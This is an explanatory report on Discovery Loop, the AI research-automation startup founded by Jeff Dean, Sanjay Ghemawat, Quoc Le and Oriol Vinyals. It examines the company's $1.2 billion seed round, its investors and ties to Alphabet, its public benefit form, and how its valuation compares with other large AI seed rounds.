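# Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion seed round and its plan to automate research

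## The company, its founders and the events from August to December 2026

Discovery Loop is an artificial intelligence company in Palo Alto, California. Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, all from Google, founded it in August 2026. On 2 December they announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in its first round of funding. The company aims to build AI that does research by itself, beginning with AI research and moving on to science and engineering.

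Discovery Loop says science depends on a loop that people now work through by hand: they propose an experiment, carry it out, examine the results, refine the approach and repeat. The company wants AI agents to work through the whole loop, with thousands of experiments running at once. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as code and search. Unlike a simple chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can write a program, run it, read the error message, correct the mistake and continue for hours. The plan requires a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models.

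Discovery Loop is a startup, a young company that hopes to grow fast and relies on investors' money until it earns enough of its own. Much of that money usually comes from venture capital firms, which raise it from pension funds, universities and wealthy families. These firms buy shares in many young companies, knowing that most will disappoint and hoping that a few will earn enough to make up for the rest. Startups sell their shares in stages called rounds. The seed round is the first substantial sale to outside investors and usually comes before the company has a product. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led Discovery Loop's seed round, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also took part.

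### What the founders did at Google

Dean, who is 58, earned a doctorate in computer science from the University of Washington in 1996 and joined Google in 1999. In June 2026 he spoke to graduates at the university and recalled Google as a company of 20 people working above what is now a T-Mobile store in Palo Alto, GeekWire reported. Ghemawat was also an early employee. The two became known for pair programming, in which two people write code together. Willison (2018), which recommended a New Yorker profile of them, described them as the first and only engineers to reach level 11 at Google, the rank of Senior Fellow.

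Their best-known joint work is in distributed systems, software that makes many separate computers act as one. Google needed this early on, because no single machine could hold a copy of the web, and among thousands of cheap machines some are always broken. Between 2003 and 2006 Dean and Ghemawat published papers on three such systems, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026), credits with laying much of the ground for big data and cloud computing:

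- The Google File System cuts large files into pieces and keeps several copies of each piece on different machines, so that a dead disk loses nothing.
- MapReduce lets a programmer process enormous amounts of data by writing two short functions. To count how often each word occurs on the web, the "map" function counts words page by page, on thousands of machines at once, and the "reduce" function adds up the counts for each word. The system hands out the work and repeats whatever a failed machine left undone.
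- Bigtable stores structured records in what looks to the programmer like one huge table, though its rows sit on many machines.

Spanner, a later system, is a database spread across data centres on different continents. It keeps their data consistent, so after a change is made in one place, queries everywhere else return the updated data.

Dean and Ghemawat's earlier work bears fairly directly on Discovery Loop's plan. Running thousands of experiments in parallel requires dividing them among machines, detecting crashes and keeping track of the results, and the two spent years on this kind of problem.

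In 2011 Dean set up Google Brain, the company's deep learning research team, with Andrew Ng, Greg Corrado and others. Deep learning trains large neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Axios, in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, also counts Le as a co-founder. The team drew wide attention in 2012 with a network that learned to pick out cats in YouTube videos without labelled images. Dean later promoted TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, and the TPU, a chip Google designed for the arithmetic that neural networks need.

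Le and Vinyals are researchers who, with Ilya Sutskever, published the sequence-to-sequence method in 2014. In this method, one neural network reads a string of words and another writes a new string in response, such as a French translation of an English sentence. Today's chatbots developed partly from that idea. Le also worked on automated machine learning, in which a program searches for better neural network designs. He helped write and direct the Google system that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini 4* on the financial news site 华尔街见闻. Vinyals led AlphaStar, which learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of top human players.

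In 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it already owned, to form Google DeepMind. Dean became chief scientist and helped direct work on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. Vinyals co-led Gemini, as 9to5Google noted in *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026).

Discovery Loop's home page credits the four founders, between them, with leading the creation of about two dozen systems and techniques. "Leading" seems too strong for some of them, most clearly AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

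Vinyals contributed to AlphaFold, but Demis Hassabis and John Jumper led the project and shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. AlphaFold is also one of the few natural science projects in the founders' record. Nearly everything else is computing, so the record is much better evidence for the first stage of the plan, automating AI research, than for the medicines and solar energy that are supposed to follow.

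### The departure of 5 August 2026

At the end of the working day in London on Wednesday 5 August, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, told staff that Hassabis was stepping down. Minutes later, news broke that Dean and several other researchers were leaving, as Nolan recounted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026). Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nobody took over the title of chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that they saw power moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, but a Google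 spokesperson disputed this.

In the messages to staff that Pichai and Hassabis published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that after 27 years at Google, Dean "wants to try something new" and that Google was "excited to support him in that". Google would invest in the new company, supply it with cloud computing and work with it on a research framework for machine learning systems. Pichai named Dean and Ghemawat as the people leaving and did not mention Le or Vinyals.

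Dean told Wired that the idea for the company had come together only in recent weeks, according to GeekWire, though in his June speech he had already listed tools that speed up scientific discovery among the problems worth solving. He told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that went against its purely financial interests, a freedom he linked to leaving a publicly traded company. Discovery Loop's legal form allows this because it is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns.

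Many people outside Google were more pessimistic, and Axios quoted some of them in *Google's AI leadership shuffle*. Peter J. Liu, formerly of Google, said that Gemini's leadership had now gone and predicted that more talent would follow. Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer at Google, wrote "it's so over". Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% during the day and closed 4.03% down, according to 凤凰网. It is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the news about Dean, since investors learned about Hassabis the same afternoon. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were not connected.

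The gloom followed repeated delays to Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model, which the company had promised for June, then for mid-July, and still had not released in August. Engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed a failure to prioritize coding ability, and described 60-hour weeks and burnout. Some staff were also angry about an April agreement that let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, resigned over the agreement in June after trying to get Dean to help oppose it.

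Several other well-known researchers had already left that year:

- David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in January to found a startup, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (2026).
- Noam Shazeer, another co-lead of Gemini, left for OpenAI in June. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of the team at his startup Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026).
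- Jumper left for Anthropic within a day of Shazeer's exit, and two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a firm that tracks research and engineering staff through public information. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. The laboratory was therefore still growing, and its main losses were senior staff and its former appeal to researchers. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, said that research-minded people were increasingly leaving to set up on their own and taking friends with them, a description that fits Discovery Loop.

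Pichai's account and the gloomier one can both be true, because Google lost four senior people but kept a stake in what they do next. Anil's verdict came too early, because by December Google had released Gemini 4, which ranks among the strongest public models.

### From launch to closing

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 August | The founders announce Discovery Loop, with the lead investors chosen and the seed round still open |
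| 7 August | Dean, on stage at Stanford, jokes that he was unemployed for one second |
| August | Business Insider reports talks to raise about $1 billion |
| August to December | The team grows from 4 people to 43 |
| 2 December | Dean announces that the round has closed at $1.2 billion |

The founders had expected to close the seed round sooner. In the launch thread, which Jacobs reprinted in *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*, Dean wrote that they would close it "over the next few weeks". Wilson Sonsini (2026), the company's law firm, also described the financing as still in progress on launch day. This report relies on Stanciuc (2026), *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, for Business Insider's account of talks at a valuation of around $10 billion.

 

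Dean wrote in December of the "three months" since launch, while Stanciuc called the company four months old. The period from 5 August to 2 December is three days short of four months. Dean gave a date for the announcement but not for the closing. Investors can pay into a round in stages, so the company may have had some of the money well before December.

Discovery Loop was certainly hiring before then. Thousands of people applied within 24 hours of the launch, Dean wrote, and the founders held more than 400 in-person interviews before they had an office, mostly over coffee at a favourite café. If the 43 include the founders, the company has hired 39 people, or about one for every ten interviews. Dean and Ghemawat, who jointly won the ACM Prize in Computing in 2012, are two of three team members who hold the prize, a leading award for computer scientists in early or mid-career. Several others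 on the team won medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students.

Discovery Loop has 43 employees, a small staff for a company with this much money. The founders say they want a lean team that works in one place. The round comes to about $28 million per employee. Salaries alone would probably take many years to use that up, and much of the rest will probably go to compute.

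## Who put up the $1.2 billion

Six firms and more than 200 individuals invested in the round. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led it, joined by Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet. *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) names seven of the individuals but gives no amounts for any investor, so the famous names are a poor guide to where the money came from. If 200 people had each put in $500,000, they would have supplied $100 million, a twelfth of the total.

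### The venture capital firms

A lead investor negotiates the terms of a round, above all the share price, and the other investors accept those terms. The lead usually invests one of the largest amounts and often gets a board seat. Radical is a Toronto firm that specializes in AI. Vinod Khosla, a co-founder of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, founded Khosla Ventures.

The founders seem to have found lead investors quickly, when the company consisted of four people and a plan. According to Jacobs and Dean, the founders showed slides to "a handful of VC firms" and chose two of them, and Radical saw the slides only a few weeks before the launch.

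Dean called the round "oversubscribed", which means that investors wanted more shares than the company had planned to sell. A company in that position can turn some investors away, raise the price or take more money than it intended. Discovery Loop may have taken more money, since the final figure was a fifth above the roughly $1 billion reported in August. But Dean gave neither the original target nor the amount the company turned down, and any company can make a round oversubscribed by setting a low target. His description is therefore decent evidence of strong demand, but it doesn't show how strong that demand was.

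Two of the other firms, Kleiner Perkins and Doerr Capital, have old ties to Google. Kleiner Perkins invested in Google in 1999, and its *Partnerships* page names John Doerr as the partner responsible and as a current director of Alphabet. Doerr Capital is his firm, so an Alphabet director has a personal interest in a company that Alphabet both finances and supplies. Kleiner Perkins' *Mamoon Hamid* page lists both Discovery Loop and Anthropic, a likely competitor, among the firm's investments.

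### Radical's reasons for investing

In *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, Jacobs and Rosenberg explain why Radical invested. They repeat the company's case for automating the experimental loop and add that this requires both state-of-the-art models and enormous computer clusters. Few teams have experience with both, and they think this one has worked on everything from chips to products that billions of people use.

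Most of the post is about the founders. Jacobs and Rosenberg describe Dean as "widely considered the greatest software engineer of all time" and say three of the four founders are among the most-cited AI researchers. They name no customer except Discovery Loop itself, forecast no revenue and propose no test of whether the plan is working. That is normal for a seed investment, because there are no results to discuss yet, but it means their case rests almost entirely on the founders' past performance. Radical is also an interested party, because its shares gain value if others come to share its enthusiasm, and the post ends with an appeal for job applicants.

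The argument is least developed on the natural sciences, moving from machine learning to engineering, medicine, materials and clean energy in a single sentence. Describing research as a slow sequence of experiments is also too simple, since drug companies have long used robots to test many thousands of compounds in parallel.

Neither Dean's launch thread nor the law firm's announcement gives Khosla Ventures' reasons.

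### The individuals

| Investor | Known for | Tie to Google |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks; shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics | Worked there from 2013 to 2023 |
| Yann LeCun | Neural networks for recognizing images | |
| John Hennessy | Computer processor design; former president of Stanford | Became chair of Alphabet's board in 2018 |
| Jennifer Doudna | CRISPR gene editing; shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry | |
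| Fei-Fei Li | ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that helped start the deep learning boom | Chief AI scientist at Google Cloud, 2017–2018 |
| Raquel Urtasun | Founder of Waabi, a self-driving truck company | |
| Vint Cerf | Co-designer of the internet's basic protocols | Joined in 2005 |

Four of the seven have worked for Google or served on its parent's board. They were well placed to judge the founders' ability, probably better than the venture capitalists were, but they are also former colleagues, and people invest in former colleagues for reasons besides the merits of the plan. Doudna is the only one of the seven whose field is a laboratory science, the kind of work Discovery Loop hopes to take on later.

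Some of these people have their own AI companies. Dartmouth's *Yann LeCun* biography describes him as executive chairman of AMI Labs, after seven years as Meta's chief AI scientist. AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March. It is building a different kind of AI from Discovery Loop's but needs the same scarce researchers and chips.

On the day Discovery Loop launched, LeCun also became partners with Vinyals, one of its founders, in a new venture fund, 224 Ventures, which the investor Shaun Johnson runs. The three agreed to invest only through the fund, vote on investments together and split any profits equally, according to The Next Web's *Yann LeCun’s second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M*. But Dean listed LeCun as an individual investor in Discovery Loop and did not explain how LeCun holds the shares. LeCun may have committed the money before the agreement took effect, or the fund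 may own the stake, in which case Vinyals would collect a third of the partners' profit on an investment in his own company.

The fund's main pool of money is an unlikely source, because it is for investments of $1 million to $5 million in startups worth less than $100 million. Discovery Loop's reported valuation is about a hundred times that limit. But The Next Web also reported that 224 had put more than $60 million into larger AI companies through special-purpose vehicles, separate entities that each hold a particular investment. One of those could have bought the shares.

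Dean has also invested in other people's companies, including 37 AI startups over two years, according to Fortune (2025). One is World Labs, which Li co-founded, so Li and Dean have each put money into the other's company. Another is Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that has built its own system for automating machine learning research, and two more, Profluent Bio and Latent Labs, use AI to design proteins. Discovery Loop could end up competing with several companies in which its chief executive owns shares. These stakes are usually small, and cross-investment is common in Silicon Valley. But it means the supporters are a closely connected group, and their backing does not amount to 200 independent judgments of the company.

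### Alphabet as former employer, shareholder and supplier

Alphabet employed all four founders until August, and now owns part of their company and rents it computing power. GeekWire reported that Google would supply computing power for at least the first year, while Wilson Sonsini described a "long-term partnership" with Alphabet for cloud and compute. The two descriptions are compatible, but neither gives a price, an end date or any indication of whether Discovery Loop may buy from Google's competitors.

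An investor that is also a supplier can get its money back as sales. Suppose, for illustration, that Alphabet pays $100 million for shares and Discovery Loop then spends $100 million on Google Cloud. Alphabet gets its cash back, less the cost of running the machines, and keeps the shares. In effect, it has exchanged computer time for shares. Its accounts also look better, because the share purchase counts as an investment rather than an expense, while the $100 million in cloud sales counts as revenue. Someone reading only the cloud division's figures would see growing demand and might not realize that Alphabet had funded it.

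But Discovery Loop has many other investors, and if compute is its biggest cost, much of their money may go to Google too. Alphabet could then receive more from the company than it put in. Their money would be ordinary outside revenue for Google, so it would be unfair to call it circular. eWeek's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Lands Billion-Dollar Google Cloud Deal* (2026) reported on an agreement between Google and another young AI company, and a bill of that size would use up most of Discovery Loop's round.

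*Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, measures how common such arrangements are. It covers 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI firms from 2021 to 2025, and defines a relationship as circular if the two firms also traded with each other at any point in those years. By that definition, 16.1% of the deals were circular, and they accounted for 46.4% of total deal value. In 64% of cases the investor was the supplier, as Alphabet is here.

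The 46.4% probably overstates how much money is actually circular, because Frost and colleagues could not see how much each investor contributed to a deal. If one investor in a round also trades with the company, they count the whole round. On that method, all $1.2 billion of Discovery Loop's round would be circular, even if Alphabet had supplied only a small part of it.

A supplier can have legitimate reasons to finance its customer. A cloud company can see how heavily a startup uses its machines and how fast that use is growing, which an outside investor would struggle to learn. The startup secures computing power that is hard to get. These motives fit Alphabet and Discovery Loop well enough, and the arrangement is not improper in itself.

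Officials worry about what happens when many such deals overlap. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of the financial system was becoming more likely to spread to others. If AI earns less than people expect, a supplier that has invested in its customers loses both sales and the value of its shares in them. If it has borrowed in expectation of those sales, its lenders are exposed as well. The BIS had raised a similar concern in June about chipmakers and cloud companies that take stakes in AI laboratories, which then commit to buying from them for years. The parties often disclose the terms poorly, Quartz (2026) reported, and the BIS saw a risk that borrowers would pledge the same asset more than once.

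Discovery Loop is a very small part of this. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank put the debts and off-balance-sheet commitments of the largest cloud companies at more than $4 trillion, and expected them to issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion share sale equals about 0.4% of that bond total. It also creates no debt to repay, so if the company failed, the losses would fall mostly on its investors. The deal has a similar structure to the ones that worry the Bank, and its parties have disclosed similarly little, but it does not pose the same danger.

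The arrangement is better for Alphabet than losing people to a rival, as it lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI. Alphabet keeps a research partner and a share of any success, and gains a cloud customer. It may also find it easier to buy Discovery Loop or rehire its people later, as it once rehired Shazeer.

### How far the public benefit form binds

Dean's remark that the company might decide against its own financial interests has a basis in Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs public benefit corporations such as Discovery Loop. The law requires such a company to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates it. The directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit.

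The law does not specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet the balancing duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision and do not choose something that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board could meet this low standard while putting profit first nearly every time.

Only shareholders can sue the directors to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. Patients, scientists and the public cannot sue, even if the stated purpose concerns them. At the reported valuation, 2% of Discovery Loop would be worth about $200 million, a sixth of the round. The founders could probably reach that threshold, and perhaps the lead investors and Alphabet could too. Most of the 200 individuals would have to join with many other shareholders to reach it.

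The reporting duty is also modest. At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement of its public benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the relevant facts and its own assessment of its success. It doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require this.

So the corporate form mainly gives directors more discretion, rather than new duties. That discretion is most clearly useful if someone offers to buy the company. Directors who sell an ordinary Delaware corporation for cash must generally seek the best price, but Discovery Loop's directors could consider a lower bid from a buyer more likely to continue the research. The form makes less difference to everyday decisions, because courts seldom second-guess the directors of ordinary companies either.

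Discovery Loop's purpose may also be too broad to constrain it much. Dean describes the aim as bringing "the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster", which would cover almost any research product that sold well. The wording in the certificate may be narrower. Since 2020, Delaware has also allowed a majority of the voting shares to abandon the form, unless the company's own documents require more. Dean's freedom to turn down money therefore depends mainly on who controls the votes. Leaving a publicly traded company removes the pressure of quarterly results, but venture capital funds have to return money to their own investors, usually after about ten years.

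### What the parties have not disclosed

Dean's announcement, Pichai's memo and the law firm's notice all leave out the facts that would settle who has power over Discovery Loop:

- how much each investor paid and what percentage of the company it owns
- who sits on the board, and which investors can appoint directors
- whether the founders' shares carry extra votes
- how much of the $1.2 billion arrived as cash.

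It is not known whether any of the round is cloud credit, which is a right to use Google's machines, rather than money. Wilson Sonsini mentioned the financing and the compute partnership separately, which is consistent with two contracts but does not prove that there are two. Discovery Loop could not use credit to pay salaries or buy chips from other companies, and the credit's dollar value would depend on prices that Google sets.

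Some of this may become public anyway. A Delaware startup's certificate of incorporation, which anyone can order from the state for a fee, normally sets out the classes of shares, their voting rights and their power to elect directors. The certificate would not normally list the shareholders or show what Discovery Loop pays Google.

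## What the company is worth

Discovery Loop did not disclose a valuation when it closed the round. Dean announced the amount raised but not the share price or the percentage sold, and Reuters' *AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026) gives no valuation either. The two figures that have circulated, $10 billion and $50 billion, both come from Business Insider's unnamed sources.

### The two reported figures

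The $10 billion figure comes from the August talks about raising roughly $1 billion. By 12 September the reported target had risen to about $50 billion. The Chinese news outlet 界面's *AI初创公司Discovery Loop据报寻求融资，估值目标500亿美元* (2026) relayed the higher figure but warned that the terms could change and that the company might not be able to raise money at that price. On the day the round closed, Stanciuc was still citing the August figures.

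It is unclear whether the $50 billion valuation was for the seed round. 界面 described a "new round" and treated the August talks as a separate attempt, which suggests a later financing that Discovery Loop has not announced. But the seed round was still open in September, so the higher valuation could have applied to the last part of it.

Some AI startups sell shares at two prices in quick succession. The law firm Foley's *The Art of the Two-Step* gives the example of a lead investor who buys at a $200 million valuation three to eight weeks before others buy at $500 million. Weston Moyer of MVP Ventures estimated that about a quarter of the deals he had seen in recent months used two valuations for what was essentially one round, according to Newcomer's *AI Frenzy Brings Dual Valuation Deals into the Mainstream*. There is no evidence that Discovery Loop did this, but if it had sold $1 billion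 of shares at a $10 billion valuation and another $200 million at $50 billion, its investors would own about 10.4% of the company. They would have paid an average price based on a valuation of about $11.6 billion, yet the company could truthfully have advertised $50 billion.

Most of the money probably came in at a valuation of about $10 billion. The founders had chosen their lead investors, who negotiate the price, by 5 August, more than a month before the higher figure appeared. The final $1.2 billion is also close to the amount in the August report. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) noted that some financial databases value the company at about $10 billion in the seed round, but they may have copied the figure from Business Insider.

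In mid-November FutureSearch forecast the valuation in Discovery Loop's first priced round led by an investor other than Alphabet. Its median was $25 billion, and the middle 50% of its forecast ran from $2.5 billion to $50 billion. It gave a probability of about 20% that no such round would be reported by the end of 2027, and counted that outcome as a valuation of zero. The $25 billion is a forecast for that round, not an estimate of the valuation the seed investors paid.

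FutureSearch halved Discovery Loop's $50 billion target partly because asking prices tend to shrink before a deal closes. Its example is Thinking Machines Lab, another young AI company. Reuters reported that Thinking Machines was in early talks at about $50 billion in November 2025, and FutureSearch says the company eventually raised money at about $45 billion. A drop of a tenth over about a year does little to justify cutting Discovery Loop's target by half.

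### Pre-money and post-money

A company's pre-money valuation is its agreed worth just before the new money arrives. The post-money valuation is that figure plus the new money. The investors' share of the company is the amount they paid divided by the post-money valuation.

| Reported valuation | Share bought if the figure is post-money | Share bought if the figure is pre-money |
| --- | --- | --- |
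| $10 billion | 1.2 ÷ 10 = 12% | 1.2 ÷ 11.2 = 10.7% |
| $50 billion | 1.2 ÷ 50 = 2.4% | 1.2 ÷ 51.2 = 2.3% |

Neither Stanciuc nor 界面 specifies which kind of valuation the sources meant, but the difference is small compared with the fivefold gap between the two reports. At $50 billion, six firms and more than 200 individuals would have shared less than 2.5% of the company. Lead investors usually want a much larger stake than that would allow, which is another reason to doubt that the higher figure applied to the whole round.

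Discovery Loop's $10 billion valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the total number of shares. The investors bought only about an eighth of those shares, so the valuation doesn't mean that anyone would pay $10 billion for the whole company. The new shares may also carry better rights than the rest. Venture investors normally buy preferred shares, and according to the databases FutureSearch consulted, Discovery Loop's investors did too. If the company is sold for a low price, holders of preferred shares can usually recover their investment before anyone else gets paid.

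Suppose the investors paid $1.2 billion for 12% of the company and it later sold for $2 billion. If they held ordinary shares, they would receive $240 million. Preferred shares usually entitle investors to get their money back first, so they would instead recover the full $1.2 billion, leaving $800 million for the founders and employees, who own most of the company. A preferred share is therefore worth more than an ordinary one, and a valuation that applies the preferred price to every share is too high. Discovery Loop has not published its terms, so the size of the overvaluation is unknown.

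### How investors price a company without revenue

Investors usually value an established business from its profits or, if it is growing fast, from a multiple of its revenue. Discovery Loop has reported neither profits nor revenue. The valuation of such a company often comes from negotiating how much money it needs and how much of the company the founders will give up in return. If the founders want $1.2 billion and will part with 12%, the valuation is $10 billion, and nobody has to forecast a profit. Both sides also look at what investors recently paid for similar teams.

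An investor can then check the price by working backwards from success. The following example is an illustration, not a forecast for Discovery Loop.

An investor who pays $100 million at a post-money valuation of $10 billion gets 1% of the company. That percentage falls when the company issues new shares to raise more money, which is called dilution. Three more rounds that each sold a fifth of the company would cut the stake roughly in half, to about 0.5%. To get back ten times the investment, or $1 billion, the investor would then need the whole company to be worth about $200 billion. At an entry valuation of $50 billion, the $100 million buys only 0.2%. The same dilution would cut that to about 0.1%, and the company would have to be worth about $1 trillion.

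If an investment has a one in ten chance of returning ten times the money and otherwise returns nothing, the investor only breaks even on average. Someone who makes ten such bets of equal size can expect to lose nine and get all the money back from the tenth, after waiting perhaps ten years.

To triple the money on average over those ten years, the investor needs better odds or a larger success. Tripling is a return of about 11.6% a year. With the same dilution, if success means a company worth $1 trillion, an investor who enters at a $10 billion valuation needs a 6% chance of success, and one who enters at $50 billion needs a 30% chance.

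This arithmetic is a little too pessimistic, because a failed company with valuable staff and unspent cash rarely returns nothing to its investors. Microsoft hired most of the team at Inflection AI, a startup that had raised $1.5 billion, and licensed its technology. A deal like that may give investors their money back, but not ten times as much, so they still depend on a small chance of an enormous success.

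### Whether such prices are reasonable

Jordan Jacobs of Radical bases his case for the company's value on the founders' rare talent, calling them "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever" in Jacobs and Dean. Radical has its own money at stake, but Google's deal for Noam Shazeer and colleagues shows that large companies will pay more than $2 billion for such people. Discovery Loop's post-money valuation of $10 billion implies a pre-money valuation of $8.8 billion, or $2.2 billion for each of the four founders. That is high but not absurd compared with the Shazeer deal.

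The other argument is the size of the market. In GeekWire in May 2026, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who is mostly critical of these valuations, explained why investors accept them. OpenAI went seven years without a consumer product. After it released ChatGPT in late 2022, its revenue rose from almost nothing to more than $10 billion in three years. Anthropic also had no product in 2022. An investor who insisted on revenue would have missed both companies. If Discovery Loop could sell a system that does useful research in many industries, its market might be as large as theirs.

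Those two companies are the best evidence for high prices, but people remember them because they succeeded. Tom Biegala of Bison Ventures told Fortune (2025) that investors sometimes mistakenly expect every new AI model company to look like OpenAI or Anthropic. He thinks they are paying for "option value", the chance that a company becomes the next OpenAI or Anthropic.

Ali Ghodsi, chief executive of the software company Databricks, was blunter, saying in December 2025 that companies worth billions with zero revenue are "clearly a bubble", according to Fortune (2025). That goes too far as a general rule, since it would also have condemned early investments in OpenAI. The investor Howard Marks (2025) was more cautious in *Is It a Bubble?* He listed billion-dollar seed rounds for startups with "no clear product" among his causes for concern, as The Irish Times' *Is there an AI bubble?* (2025)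 reported, but did not declare AI as a whole a bubble. Marks called the investors' attitude "lottery-ticket thinking", meaning that the chance of an enormous prize leads them to back a company that will very probably fail. But a high chance of failure doesn't by itself make an investment bad. Given the dilution in the example above, a 5% chance of a trillion-dollar company would be a good bet at $10 billion and a terrible one at $50 billion.

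Etzioni makes the most detailed case against these prices. He examined twelve AI laboratories with a combined valuation of about $127 billion, though none had a product on general sale, and concluded that investors were "pricing CVs, not products". Famous founders had attracted large sums before. Magic Leap, which made augmented-reality headsets, raised $3.5 billion over nine years, but its product flopped. The video service Quibi raised $1.75 billion and lasted six months.

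Etzioni also calculates that if eleven of the twelve fail, the winner must be worth about $1.3 trillion, because early-stage investors aim for ten times their money. This seems to confuse the return investors want from a successful company with the return they want from the whole group. They want ten times their money from a success because they expect most of the others to fail, and they would be happy with much less from the group. To triple the combined value, the winner would need to be worth about $380 billion, or about $760 billion if dilution halved the investors' stakes. Even so, very few companies have ever been worth that much.

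His comparison with biotechnology is more convincing. New drug companies also have no revenue, spend about a decade on development and usually fail. Etzioni cites a Bentley University study of 319 biotech companies that went public between 1997 and 2016. More than half of them failed, but the group still created over $100 billion in net value for shareholders. So investing in research companies without revenue can be profitable. But biotech investors usually provide money in stages, as results arrive, and can stop if a result is bad. Investors in the AI laboratories tend to commit a large sum at once, based on the founders' records. Discovery Loop's investors may have done the same. Dean has not disclosed whether any of the $1.2 billion depends on milestones.

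Competition among investors pushes prices up further. Estimates of what a company without a product is worth vary widely, and when many firms want to invest, the founders can sell to the most optimistic. Economists call the resulting tendency to overpay the winner's curse. Pessimists can bet against a public company's shares and bring the price down, but in a private round they can only stay out. The law firm Goodwin's *When Everyone Wants In* (2026) finds that founders can now insist on unusually favourable terms, but only in the narrow part of the market where investors compete intensely or the founders have a strong enough record or revenue forecast. Discovery Loop's round was oversubscribed and its founders have outstanding records, so the price probably reflects their bargaining power as well as the company's prospects.

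The reasoning about averages works only for someone who makes many such bets. But a seed round this large ties much more of a lead investor's fund to one company than is normal, as *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), an article from HedgeCo Insights, points out. Spreading the money over a dozen AI laboratories would help only partly, because a general fall in demand for AI would hurt them all.

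At $10 billion, the price is high but defensible. Someone who thinks the founders have a 6% chance of building a trillion-dollar company could reasonably pay it, and the founders' record makes that belief optimistic but not foolish. At $50 billion, the same calculation requires a 30% chance. Justifying that estimate would take evidence from the company's own research, and Discovery Loop had published none when it closed the round.

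## How the round compares with other very large AI seed rounds

Discovery Loop's round is the second largest that people in the industry have called a seed. Only Thinking Machines Lab, founded by former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati, has raised a larger one. All five companies below were less than a year old and had no product when they raised the money.

| Company | Date | Amount | Valuation | Age | Product at the time |
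| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking Machines Lab | July 2025 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 5 months | None; promised one within months |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Undisclosed | 4 months | None |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | $5.1 billion | About 5 months | None |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | $3.5 billion pre-money | 4 months | None |
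| Humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | $4.48 billion | 3 months | None; planned one for early 2026 |

The first and last rows are based on the companies' own announcements, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) and *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026). The valuation of Ineffable, David Silver's company, comes from AgentScout's *Weekly Funding Roundup* (2026), and its founding date of late 2025 comes from FastAIJobs' *The Biggest AI Startup Funding Rounds of 2026*. The next two largest seed rounds after those in the table are Unconventional AI's $475 million and Periodic Labs' $300 million, according to CryptoRank's *The Largest Recent Seed Rounds Are All For AI Companies*.

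If the published valuations are post-money, subtracting the new money leaves Humans& and Ineffable each worth exactly $4 billion before their rounds. This suggests that investors settled on a round number for a famous team and then added the cash. The same subtraction gives $10 billion for Thinking Machines, the valuation SiliconANGLE said the company had discussed before the number "shot up" to $12 billion. If the earlier figure was pre-money and the later one post-money, the valuation may not have risen at all.

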